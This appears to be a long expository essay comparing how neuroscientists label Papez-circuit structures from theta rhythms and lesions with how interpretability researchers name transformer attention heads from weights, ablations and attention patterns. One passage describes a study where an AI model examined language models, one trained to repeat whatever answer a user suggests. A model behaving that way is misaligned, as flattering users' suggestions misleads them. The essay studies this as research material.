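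*Bi-Directional Theta Modulation between the Septo-Hippocampal System and the Mammillary Area* reports that in freely moving rats, theta around the mammillary bodies became weaker and faster after septal inactivation but did not disappear, so the septum does not explain all of it. The remaining rhythm may come from Gudden's ventral tegmental nucleus in the midbrain, where neurons often begin firing theta bursts seconds before the hippocampus does. This timing makes it unlikely that the hippocampus starts their rhythm, although something else could be driving both sites and reach the midbrain first.

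The source of theta in the anteroventral nucleus is also uncertain. Dillingham and colleagues cite one experiment in which theta survived damage to the dorsal hippocampus, and another in which a local anaesthetic in the mammillary bodies weakened it. This suggests that some of the rhythm reaches the nucleus from the mammillary bodies. But slow stimulation of the fibres from the hippocampus increases theta in the anterior thalamus, so the hippocampus probably contributes too.

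Albo tried to separate these possibilities statistically. Partial coherence removes from two signals whatever a third can predict, then checks whether the two are still synchronised. This analysis identified the hippocampus as synchronising the rhythmic anteroventral neurons with the retrosplenial cortex. A second method, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another, found that the anteroventral nucleus influenced both the hippocampus and the retrosplenial cortex, and that the hippocampus also influenced the retrosplenial cortex.

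These results don't easily support Papez's loop, because the influence from the hippocampus to the retrosplenial cortex runs against the loop's direction. The analysis also covered only three sites. If the septum drives all three, and the hippocampal recording follows it with the least noise, partial coherence will make the hippocampus look like the source.

McNaughton and Vann (2022), in *Construction of complex memories via parallel distributed cortical-subcortical iterative integration*, make a more specific case for loops. They argue that the range of theta frequencies fits the time a signal needs to travel from the cortex to deeper structures and back. They propose that signals pass repeatedly through several parallel versions of Papez's loop, and that each pass strengthens the wanted memory against its competitors. The timing is compatible with this account, but a rhythm imposed by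 the septum could have the same period without any signal travelling around a loop.

We can also infer little about what neurons are signalling from a shared rhythm. Tsanov, Chah and colleagues (2011), in *Theta-Modulated Head Direction Cells in the Rat Anterior Thalamus*, found that 39% of the head-direction cells in the anteroventral nucleus fired rhythmically at theta frequency. Lomi, Jeffery and Mitchell (2023), in *Convergence of location, direction, and theta in the rat anteroventral thalamic nucleus*, also found place cells there, and cells that followed theta, direction or both. *Phase Precession Relative to Turning Angle in Theta‐Modulated Head Direction Cells* reports that some of the rhythmic direction cells fire at different points in the theta cycle depending on how the animal is turning.

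Theta becomes stronger and faster as a rat runs faster, and a rat that is learning a maze is usually running, so theta recorded during learning may partly reflect movement. McNaughton and Vann point out that theta also responds strongly when a threat makes an animal freeze. They reject the choice between memory and emotion, partly because interfering with structures throughout the Papez circuit can reduce anxiety in standard tests. Papez could have cited theta during freezing as evidence for his theory, so the rhythm alone does not favour the memory label over the emotion label.

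Even if the theta rhythm does play a role in memory, a brain site's activity could follow the rhythm without the site being necessary for memory. The same problem arises with induction heads in transformers. These attention heads find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token that came after it, but the attention pattern alone does not show that the model relies on them.

### Damaging the source of the rhythm

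If the anterior thalamic nuclei generate hippocampal theta, as Albo suggested they might, destroying them should greatly weaken it. In their 2022 review, Aggleton and colleagues report only modest changes in the theta band in CA1 after such lesions. The nuclei may still use or adjust the rhythm, but the hippocampus can evidently produce it without them.

Damage one step earlier in the circuit has a clearer effect. In *Mammillothalamic Disconnection Alters Hippocampocortical Oscillatory Activity and Microstructure*, Dillingham, Milczarek and colleagues (2019) cut the mammillothalamic tract in rats and recorded from CA1 and the retrosplenial cortex. They chose the tract because earlier lesions of the mammillary bodies had often spread into the supramammillary nucleus just above, which also influences theta. The tract ends only in the anterior thalamic nuclei, so cutting it removes no direct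 input to either recording site.

The rats collected sugar pellets at both ends of a maze, which made them run at a wide range of speeds. Theta was 0.57 cycles per second slower in the hippocampus and 0.59 slower in the retrosplenial cortex in the eight lesioned rats than in the ten controls. It still sped up normally as the lesioned rats ran faster, and its overall strength did not differ between the groups. During REM sleep, the lesioned rats' theta was 0.32 cycles per second slower than the controls' in the hippocampus but not significantly slower in the retrosplenial cortex.

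Coherence between the two regions was about 0.15 higher in the lesioned rats. This makes it hard to treat synchrony as a measure of how well a memory circuit is working, because other rats with the same lesion made more errors than controls in memory tasks. Too much synchrony may be as harmful as too little, or coherence may have little to do with the deficit.

The experiment shows that the tract helps to set the speed of the theta rhythm in the hippocampus, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the mammillary bodies only pass on hippocampal signals. But it doesn't show that slower theta caused the memory problems, because Dillingham and colleagues recorded from one set of rats and tested memory in others. The lesion also had other effects that might explain the memory problems. Neurons in CA1 had fewer spines, the small projections where they receive signals, and the hippocampus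 had about 31% fewer young neurons.

Brain scans of another group of rats suggested that the lesions also reduced the structural changes that normally follow learning. The hippocampus and retrosplenial cortex of lesioned rats differed from those of controls only after the animals began training in a maze. This evidence is weak, because almost all the differences outside the lesion disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of brain locations they had tested.

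In *Inactivation of the medial mammillary nucleus attenuates theta rhythm activity*, Żakowski, Braszka and colleagues (2017) found that temporarily inactivating the medial mammillary nucleus also weakened hippocampal theta in anaesthetised rats. Inactivation reduced the size of the wave, whereas cutting the tract in awake rats mainly changed its speed. Anaesthesia could explain the difference, as could the weeks that rats with a permanent lesion have to adapt.

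### Driving the rhythm directly

If rats with a damaged tract remember better when an experimenter supplies the missing input, their thalamic neurons can evidently still support memory, which a lesion alone cannot show.

Barnett, Parr-Brownlie and colleagues (2021), in *Anterior thalamic nuclei neurons sustain memory*, tested this by using light to stimulate chosen neurons, a technique called optogenetics. They trained rats in a maze with 12 baited arms, then cut the mammillothalamic tract and used a virus to make excitatory neurons in the anterior thalamic nuclei sensitive to blue light. The lesion caused a lasting memory deficit and reduced rhythmic activity across the memory system. Bursts of blue light at 8.5 cycles per second while the rats were in the maze substantially improved their performance and increased the rhythmic activity.

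Barnett and colleagues also tested the rats without stimulation, and with light of a colour that did not activate the neurons. A third control used stimulation derived from each rat's own hippocampal activity, which improved neither memory nor the rhythm. This makes it unlikely that just any stimulation of the thalamus would have helped, and suggests that a regular pattern matters. But no control used an equally regular pattern at a different frequency, so the benefit may not depend on theta. The study's main conclusion, that increased activity in these neurons supports memory, is broader.

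Driving theta can also make memory worse. *Optogenetic frequency scrambling of hippocampal theta oscillations dissociates working memory retrieval* (2023) describes mice that explored some objects and later had to notice that one had moved. The experimenters used light to stimulate the medial septum, either at a steady 8 cycles per second or in a scrambled pattern. They scored memory on an index where 0.5 means no preference for the moved object:

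| When the light was on | Scrambled pattern | Steady 8 cycles per second |
|---|---|---|
| While the mice first explored | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| While the mice were tested | 0.47 | 0.44 |

Control mice scored 0.61 at test. Scrambling theta impaired retrieval but not the original learning, while a steady rhythm at a normal theta frequency impaired both. Each group had only six mice, but the result is hard to explain if more regular theta always means better memory. The steady light may have prevented the mice from adjusting their own rhythm to what they were doing.

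The experiment tests theta more directly than most lesions do, although stimulating the septum may also affect the hippocampus in other ways. McNaughton and Vann add that disrupting theta leaves the basic layout of place fields intact, so an animal can apparently keep its hippocampal map of a place and still have trouble using it to remember.

### Recordings and stimulation in people

Some people with severe epilepsy have electrodes in the thalamus as part of their treatment, which gives researchers a rare chance to record there. Dillingham and colleagues' 2021 review cites recordings of theta-related neurons in the human mammillary bodies and anterior thalamic nuclei, so the rhythm is not unique to rats.

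*Thalamic pathology and memory loss in early Alzheimer's disease* describes recordings made while patients with epilepsy were learning. The strength of fast gamma waves varied with the phase of slower theta waves, and this coupling between the cortex and the anterior thalamus predicted how well the patients later remembered. This links theta to memory more directly than recordings from running rats do. But attention might have both strengthened the coupling and improved memory, without the coupling itself contributing to memory.

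Stimulation gives causal evidence. Barnett and colleagues cite work from 2021 indicating that electrical stimulation of the anterior thalamic nuclei at 50 cycles per second improves working memory in people with epilepsy. They describe mixed results in rats. Strong stimulation at 130 cycles per second during training impaired learning, while weak stimulation had no effect. In a later experiment, weak stimulation improved memory at long delays, but only in rats that had received the stress hormone corticosterone. Electrical current also activates fibres passing through the nuclei, so some of these effects may come from elsewhere. The improvement in people supports the idea that the nuclei contribute to memory, but it doesn't show that they do so through theta, because 50 cycles per second is far faster than theta.

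## How are parts of a neural network named from their weights?

A transformer's weights provide more information than a traced nerve tract, because they determine exactly what a component would do with any vector that reached it. Researchers can therefore work out a lot about an attention head without running the model, and they often name heads from the result. Most of the calculations come from Elhage and colleagues, who developed them in 2021 on tiny transformers with one or two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks.

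### Where a head looks and what it writes

A head has four weight matrices, which work in pairs. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine where the head looks. At position i, the score for position j is

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. Most models shrink these scores by a constant factor. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives shares of attention that add up to 1.

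W_Q and W_K affect the attention scores only through their product, so a researcher can treat W_QᵀW_K as a single query-key matrix. The value and output matrices likewise combine into a value-output matrix, W_O W_V, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. Some names, such as "previous-token head", describe which tokens a head attends to, and others, such as "copying head", describe what it writes.

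This split can expose mistakes that a model is bound to make. Suppose a head helps complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its query-key matrix makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its value-output matrix makes "keep" raise the scores of "mind" and "bay". The head's output depends only on the token it reads, so it must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

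### A table of tokens

The individual numbers in a value-output matrix mean little to people, so researchers translate them into tokens. Each row of the embedding matrix E is the vector that enters the residual stream for one token. The unembedding matrix U turns a vector at the end of the model into a score for every possible next token.

If a head attends entirely to token s, it reads the row e_s and writes e_s W_VO, where W_VO is the value-output matrix laid out for vectors written as rows. Multiplying by U gives the resulting change in every output score. Doing this for all tokens at once gives a table:

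M = E · W_VO · U

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) represents an attention head as a table. The entry in row s and column t is the amount by which the head raises the score of token t when it attends to token s. The paper's tool, MAPS, searches these tables for relations such as country to capital.

Take an invented model with three tokens and vectors of length two. The embeddings are (2, 0) for "cat", (0, 2) for "dog" and (−1, −1) for "tea". The columns of U are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) for the same three tokens, and W_VO has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). When the head reads "cat", it writes (2, 0) · W_VO = (2, 1). This raises "cat" by 2 and "dog" by 1, and it lowers "tea" by 3. The full table is:

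| Token the head reads | Effect on "cat" | Effect on "dog" | Effect on "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | +2 | +1 | −3 |
| "dog" | +1 | +2 | −3 |
| "tea" | −1.5 | −1.5 | +3 |

Each token raises its own score most, so a researcher would call this a copying head. The two animal tokens also raise each other's scores a little, as similar tokens often do in real copying heads.

When a head divides its attention between tokens, its effect is the average of their rows in the table, weighted by attention. With 80% on "cat" and 20% on "tea", the head raises "cat" by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1.5, or 1.3. The table can summarise the head's effect because everything else the head does is linear once the attention shares are fixed.

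### The eigenvalue test for copying

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a table with 2.5 billion entries, too many to check by eye. Elhage and colleagues summarised it with its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of M is a mixture of tokens that M only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In the example, one part "cat" plus one part "dog" minus two parts "tea" comes out six times as large, so 6 is an eigenvalue. "Cat" minus "dog" comes out unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1. The remaining eigenvalue is 0.

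A positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens promotes itself, which is roughly what copying is. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many that are complex numbers. A simple summary is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1 if none are negative, as in the example, and close to 0 for a typical random matrix. By this kind of test, 10 of the 12 heads in one of the one-layer models were copying heads.

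The test can be wrong about particular tokens. Suppose that reading "cat" raises the score of "cat" by 4 and "dog" by 3, while reading "dog" lowers the score of "cat" by 2 and "dog" by 1. The eigenvalues of this table are 1 and 2, both positive, yet "dog" lowers its own score. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here 4 − 1 = 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues knew this and treated positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, not proof. They also doubted that "copying" had one right definition, since some heads in larger models copy a mixture of gender, number and tense instead of a particular word.

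Researchers still name attention heads from their weights. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses the eigenvalues of a value-output matrix to call one head in a small model a "copying or passthrough" head. This label is based on wiring, but it is better supported than the one Papez gave the anterior thalamic nuclei, because the eigenvalues describe what the head does to the information it moves.

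### Does one head feed another?

A head can affect a later head in three ways. What it writes can change the later head's queries, its keys or its values, and Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. To estimate K-composition from the weights, they multiplied the first head's value-output matrix by the second head's query-key matrix:

K-composition = ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

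Here W_OV = W_O W_V belongs to the earlier head and W_QK = W_QᵀW_K to the later one. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head's keys don't depend on any direction the earlier head writes in. Even random matrices overlap somewhat, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the score expected by chance.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that this score gives too much weight to a few strong directions. Suppose a head writes in two directions, with strengths 10 and 1. A later head that reads only the first direction scores 10/√101, or about 0.995, while one that reads only the second scores 1/√101, or about 0.1, although each shares exactly one direction with the earlier head. Their projection kernel instead measures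 how much the directions overlap and ignores their strengths.

In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, the two measures ranked pairs of heads similarly overall, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.19. Selecting pairs in this way tends to lower any correlation, but the strongest pairs are the ones researchers draw in a wiring diagram. Two people using different measures on the same weights could therefore draw quite different diagrams.

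The projection kernel was better at picking out heads that earlier experiments had named, but that does not make it right for every purpose. If a head writes ten times more strongly in one direction than in another, a later head that reads the stronger direction may well receive more from it. The composition score can also change substantially when researchers simplify the weights before calculating it.

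### Building an induction circuit on paper

The best-known circuit that researchers have worked out from weights is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. For example, two attention heads in different layers can together predict "Jones" after "Ada Jones came early, and we were glad to see Ada".

The first is a previous-token head. At "Jones", it attends to the previous word, "Ada", and adds information about that word to the residual stream vector at "Jones". It does the same at every other position.

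The second is the induction head, in a later layer. At the final "Ada", its query matches keys that carry a trace of "Ada". Only "Jones" has such a key, so the head attends there, and its value-output matrix copies "Jones" into the prediction. If e(tᵢ) is the embedding of the current token and e(tⱼ₋₁) is the embedding of the token before position j, the attention score contains the term

e(tᵢ)ᵀ W_QK W_OV e(tⱼ₋₁)

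where W_OV belongs to the previous-token head and W_QK to the induction head. The product in the middle is the one whose size K-composition measures. For the circuit to work, this term has to be large when the two tokens are the same.

Suppose the term is 4 for a match and 0 otherwise, and nothing else affects the scores. If the comma and each word are one token each, the final "Ada" can attend to 12 positions, including itself. "Jones" gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 11), or about 83% of the attention. Without the previous-token head, every score would be 0, and "Jones" would get 1/12, or about 8%.

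Elhage and colleagues checked two predictions from this account. An induction head copies, so its value-output table should have positive eigenvalues. It also matches identical tokens, so the table for its K-composition term should have positive eigenvalues too. All the induction heads scored close to the maximum on both. Elhage and colleagues had first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition, but strong composition gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues, so the test was not circular.

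The first composition diagram made the circuit look simpler than it was. Because of a programming error, the code used a shortcut that works for eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm, which happened to highlight induction and filter out other kinds of composition. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also took input from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The connection from the previous-token head was still there.

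### Virtual weights between learned features

The same multiplication works for parts much smaller than heads. Virtual weights are the net linear effect of one component or feature on a later one, computed from the weights between them. For two layers, they are the first layer's output weights multiplied by the second layer's input weights.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, calculate virtual weights between features, which they learn by training a second network to imitate a model's MLP blocks. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it reads from the residual stream, and decoder vectors, which determine what it writes at its own layer and later ones. The virtual weight from feature s to feature t is

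V = (sum of the decoder vectors of s before t reads the stream) · (encoder vector of t)

If s writes (2, 1, 0) at one layer and (1, 0, 0) at the next, the sum is (3, 1, 0). If t reads with (1, −1, 2), the dot product is V = 3 − 1 + 0 = 2. When s has an activation of 0.5, it adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the input of t.

Reading the weights this way covers only the direct path through the residual stream and excludes effects that pass through attention heads or other features. It also describes the imitation rather than the original model. Ameisen and colleagues' largest imitation of an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half the test prompts.

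Many virtual weights between features are interference weights, which don't help the computation and arise because features share limited space. For one feature, labelled "say a game name", many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games. Weighting each connection by how often the two features were active together gave clearer results, but this correction requires activations as well as weights. Most feature labels also depend on activations, since researchers usually choose them by looking at the texts on which a feature is active.

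### What the calculations leave out

A table such as M shows what a head would write if it attended to a token, but not whether the head ever attends to that token. If the head in the example never attends to "cat", it never copies "cat". Similarly, the graphs in *Circuit Tracing* follow information from one token to another but do not explain why attention moved it there.

Reading the query-key matrix only partly fills this gap. In many current models, the attention score also depends on the distance between tokens, because the model rotates queries and keys according to their positions. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that some interactions between query and key weights were strong for nearby tokens and weak or negative for distant ones. Even their "static" measure of these interactions used the usual sign of the activations on real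 text, because the weights alone did not determine whether an interaction would raise or lower attention.

The table also starts from bare token embeddings, whereas a head in a later layer reads vectors that earlier layers have changed. Some researchers pass the embeddings through the first MLP block before building the table. Elhelo and Geva compared their table-based scores with what heads in Llama-3.1-8B actually wrote. The two agreed well for most relations, but the correlation for mapping a word to its last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the heads could attend to the rest of the prompt.

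Nonlinear steps also make it harder to name parts from their weights. MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and no single matrix product describes what they do. Layer normalisation rescales the vectors entering each block, so the size of an effect depends on everything else in the residual stream.

Most of these calculations also omit bias terms, the constants that a component adds regardless of its input. If the example head had a bias that always added 6 to "tea", it would boost "tea" most whichever token it read, but M and its eigenvalues would be unchanged. The name "copying head" would still describe how the head's output varies with its input, but not which token it boosts most.

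Finally, later parts of the model may cancel a head's output or not use it. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the output weights of one head in GPT-2 small were closely aligned with words about politics. They could not tell from this whether the head makes those words more likely, and averaging its effects over a large collection of ordinary text gave no clear answer.

### One name, different evidence

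Published names often conceal which kind of evidence supports them. A researcher might call the same head an "induction head" for any of these reasons:

| Source of the label | What the researcher found | What could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Its keys draw on a previous-token head, and its value-output table copies | The head attends this way on real text |
| Attention pattern | On repeated text, it attends to the token after the earlier copy | What it writes affects the prediction |
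| Ablation | The model continues repeated text less well without it | It contributes by matching and copying |

Elhage and colleagues combined the first two kinds of evidence. Besides analysing the eigenvalues, they showed that the heads attended to the expected places in sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word patterns could not help. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), a study of models that fill in masked words, keeps all three kinds separate. It measures where each head attends, uses mean ablation to find which heads matter, and analyses the weights. Before analysing the weights, the researchers had to convert the models to versions without layer normalisation.

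Researchers usually label a head a "previous-token head" from its attention pattern alone, which can make a behaviour shared by several heads look like the job of one. Bushnaq and colleagues studied a four-layer language model in which one head gave about 60% of its attention to the previous token. That head would usually get the label, but several others in the same layer also attended to the previous token. The researchers split the layer's weights into simpler pieces that each spanned all its heads. Removing one piece of the query weights sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. This is causal evidence that the piece affects where the heads attend, but it does not show how much the model's predictions depend on that attention.

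Yamagiwa and colleagues drew a wiring diagram of GPT-2 small in which one head had unusually strong links to many others. They guessed that this head attends to its own position and passes on what it finds there. They then measured its attention and confirmed that it attends to its own position. They left open how much the head contributes, because the residual stream carries the same information forward anyway.

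### When an AI model does the naming

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can determine from a small network's weights what that network was trained to do. In one experiment, Astra also identified the copying heads in three small transformers. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra used Python to find these heads, so it was analysing the matrices with code rather than only reading the numbers.

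In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on three new transformers trained on Python code, English and Japanese in Roman letters. Kundu removed the embedding and unembedding matrices, so Claude could not build a table like M. Without the prompt suggesting it, Claude multiplied out the query-key and value-output matrices, examined their eigenvalues and calculated composition scores. In all 15 runs, its list included the head with the strongest induction pattern.

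The list sometimes also included heads that barely showed the pattern. Claude never found the strongest previous-token head in the Python model because it assumed such heads must be in the first layer. Kundu checked the names against attention patterns, so the result shows that labels from weights can predict labels from attention, but not that the models need these heads.

In another of Kundu's experiments, Claude chose different heads depending on the evidence it saw. It compared pairs of language models in which one had learned to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. From the weights alone, it identified that model every time and attributed the behaviour to heads in late layers that copied answer labels. When it could also see attention patterns, it chose heads in earlier layers that attended to the user's suggestion. An attention test confirmed the second set but not the first.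 This does not refute the first set, because Claude's claim was about what those heads write, not where they attend. Kundu did not ablate the heads, so either set or both could be responsible.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) found that Claude could read a structure correctly and still give it the wrong name. Ahmed gave Claude the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs of vehicles and animals, and Claude correctly saw that its ten outputs fell into two groups. Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs. Claude still found the two groups, but it named the classes by their usual order in CIFAR-10, and every pair it interpreted was wrong. Papez also took the function of his loop from a theory he already knew.

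Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs, and the networks were not transformers. The results still suggest that some names are harder to read from weights than others. "Copying" describes a calculation that the matrices contain, but "frog" or "emotion" depends on what the inputs represent, which the matrices alone do not specify.

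## Do names hold up when the named parts are removed?

If a head's weights show that it turns countries into their capitals, removing that head should make the model worse at naming capitals and leave its other abilities about the same. Some names have held up much better than others in this kind of test. Researchers have run it on heads named entirely from their weights, on single connections, and on induction heads, for which the evidence also includes their attention patterns and when they appear in training.

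### Naming heads from lists of word pairs

MAPS, the tool that Elhelo and Geva built to search token tables such as M, works from a list of word pairs for each relation. For country to capital, the pairs include Bulgaria and Sofia, and Chile and Santiago. For each pair, the tool finds the first word's row in M and checks whether the second word is among the k tokens that the head raises most. The head's score is the share of pairs that pass:

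score for relation R = (pairs whose second word is in the top k) / (all pairs in R)

For most relations, Elhelo and Geva set k to 10 in Pythia, a family of open language models, and to 25 in Llama 3.1, whose vocabulary is more than twice as large. They labelled a head as implementing a relation if the head scored at least 15% for that relation.

This is a lenient standard. The Pythia list has 32 countries, and a head could get the label by ranking the capital in its top ten tokens for only five of them. But ten tokens are a tiny part of a vocabulary of about 50,000, so a head would rarely pass by chance. When Elhelo and Geva applied MAPS to random matrices with the same average and spread as the real ones, none passed in five of the six models they studied. In the sixth, GPT-2 xl, five of 1,200 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.

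### Removing the capital heads

To test whether the models needed these heads, Elhelo and Geva gave them prompts such as "The capital of Chile is" and set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last token. They removed more heads until accuracy reached zero, no heads with a positive score were left, or they reached a limit, 150 in most models. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads, repeating this five times. They also tested the models without the labelled heads on control tasks that used other relations.

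These are some of the results for Pythia 12B, which has 12 billion parameters:

| Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy of intact model | Without labelled heads | Without random heads | Control tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Country to language | 94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.89 → 0.89 |
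| Word to first letter | 150 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| Adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |
| Copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.88 |

The result for capitals is very clear. Removing the heads eliminated the ability but left the model's other abilities intact, and removing 75 random heads had little effect. Nobody had looked at the model's behaviour to choose the heads, so a label read from the weights correctly predicted what removing them would do. The result for comparatives is weaker, because removing those heads also badly hurt performance on unrelated tasks.

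Even the result for capitals supports a narrower claim than "this head is a capital head". Only 31 heads in Pythia 12B had passed the 15% threshold for the relation, so more than half of the 75 that Elhelo and Geva removed did not have the label. The experiment shows that the weights rank heads usefully and that the model depends on the top-ranked heads as a group, but not that it depends on any particular head.

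The choice of control tasks also made a finding of selective damage more likely. Elhelo and Geva used a relation as a control only if fewer than 15% of the target relation's heads also implemented it. This is a sensible way to check that removing the heads has not simply broken the model, but it leaves out the relations that share the most heads with the target.

### Correct labels on heads the model can do without

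The names held up less well in Llama 3.1. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing 19 heads cut accuracy on capitals from 0.89 to 0.22, which strongly supports that label. But removing the 35 top heads for turning nouns into pronouns ("mother" into "she") left accuracy at 0.98, and removing 54 heads for translating English into Spanish raised accuracy slightly, from 0.94 to 0.97. In the 70-billion-parameter version, removing 154 pronoun heads did not lower accuracy. Elhelo and Geva report that the labelled heads mattered more than either random heads or the control comparison in 9 of 11 relations, but some of these differences were only a few percentage points.

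The pronoun labels still appear correct. In the smaller Llama model, the scores from the weights closely matched what the heads wrote on real prompts, with a correlation of 0.79, so the heads evidently do promote "she" when they read "mother". But the model did not depend on them for this task, just as it did not need the invented head Q, which wrote the right surname into a sentence that the model could complete without it.

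The test may also have missed some of what the pronoun heads do. Elhelo and Geva removed each head's output only at the last token, which in the pronoun prompts is an arrow that follows the noun. A head could write "she" into the residual stream at the noun, and a later head could copy it to the arrow.

These names held up in nearly every case as descriptions of what a head writes. For capitals, they also held up in all the models as descriptions of what the model uses the head for, but for pronouns they did not in either version of Llama.

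### More heads, and more jobs for each

MAPS also found heads that earlier circuit studies had missed. The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers who found it in 2023 named three "name mover" heads, which copy names, and two "negative name movers", which suppress them. MAPS used only the weights to identify all five, along with 21 other heads that copy names. The 2023 researchers had recognised six of these 21 as "backup" heads, which contribute when the main ones are missing.

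The others may be real name copiers that are inactive on this sentence. One of them, a head in layer 8, has a name-copying score of 0.88, computed from its weights. On the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, it promoted that name only 23% of the time. After a prompt that demonstrated name copying, it did so 92% of the time. The prompt largely determines whether the head attends to the name. A researcher who removed this head while testing only the first kind of prompt could easily have concluded that it did nothing.

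According to MAPS, the five heads in the original circuit also had other functions. Many of the mover heads in a larger version, GPT-2 medium, also map countries to capitals or years to the following year. Elhelo and Geva sorted their relations into four broad categories, such as knowledge and translation. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the labelled heads implemented relations from more than one category, though only 11% did in the larger Llama model. The label "name mover" is therefore correct for some heads but incomplete. Removing a head is a poor way to discover its other functions, because it disables all the head's functions at once and the researcher sees only the ones that the test measures.

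Testing heads with word pairs can reveal only the relations that someone thought to list, so Elhelo and Geva also asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to describe the strongest patterns in each head's table. GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the heads in two models, including one head that maps a period of time to a longer one, such as week to month or month to year. In 80% of a sample, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern existed. In most of the rest, GPT-4o described a pattern that the judges could not see. Elhelo and Geva did not test these descriptions by removing heads, so the descriptions are still labels based on wiring.

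### Why large connections can do no useful work

A head's table combines many weights, so errors in single entries tend to matter less. Labels for individual connections are less reliable because some large virtual weights are interference weights, which arise when a model stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

Suppose a model has to pass five features through a space with only two dimensions. It can space their directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. The virtual weight between two features is then the cosine of the angle between them, so each feature has a weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to its two neighbours, and −0.81 to the two features further away. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 0 to the other four, but all 20 of these weights are nonzero.

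The model can still work despite this if the features are rarely active together. When one feature has an activation of 1, its two neighbours receive 0.31, which a constant of −0.31 at each output cancels. The other two receive −0.81, which a function that turns negative numbers into zero removes. The active feature's output is 0.69, and the others are zero. But anyone who read the weights would find strong inhibition between unrelated features.

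Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied small networks of this kind. In the hardest version, 128 features passed through 16 dimensions, and each output depended on a few randomly chosen inputs. The researchers knew the true connections because they had chosen them. Real and interference weights overlapped, so no size cut-off could separate them. When they trained two networks from different starting points, the real weights tended to agree across the networks, while the interference weights varied much more.

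Olah and colleagues also pointed out that "interference weight" has more than one reasonable definition. It can mean the gap between a weight in the compressed network and the same weight in an ideal network with enough room. It can also mean a weight whose removal does not worsen the network's predictions. Under the second definition, researchers can test whether a connection is real by removing it, and they don't need to know the ideal network.

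They called the note very preliminary and asked readers to have low confidence in it, but its main result has since held up in a replication. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the toy model with one change, keeping the compressing weights fixed during training. They ranked its virtual weights in several ways, including by size and by a method that learns which weights matter by removing many at once. The learned ranking was far better at separating useful weights from interference. With enough of the interference removed, the network made better predictions than it had when intact.

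### From "IN" to "utions"

Toy models show that interference weights can exist, but not how common they are in a network trained on text. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for them in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP block with more interpretable features and wrote out all of the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total.

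One of these weights connects the token "IN" to the output "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", and the connection makes the prediction worse whenever it has any effect. A researcher who read the weights might still think the model had learned to continue "IN" with "utions", because this is the largest positive weight on the direct path from "IN" to any output.

Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities, whether good or bad. For a connection that acts directly on one token's score, they estimated it as

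effectiveness = ½ w² × average of [s² p(1 − p)]

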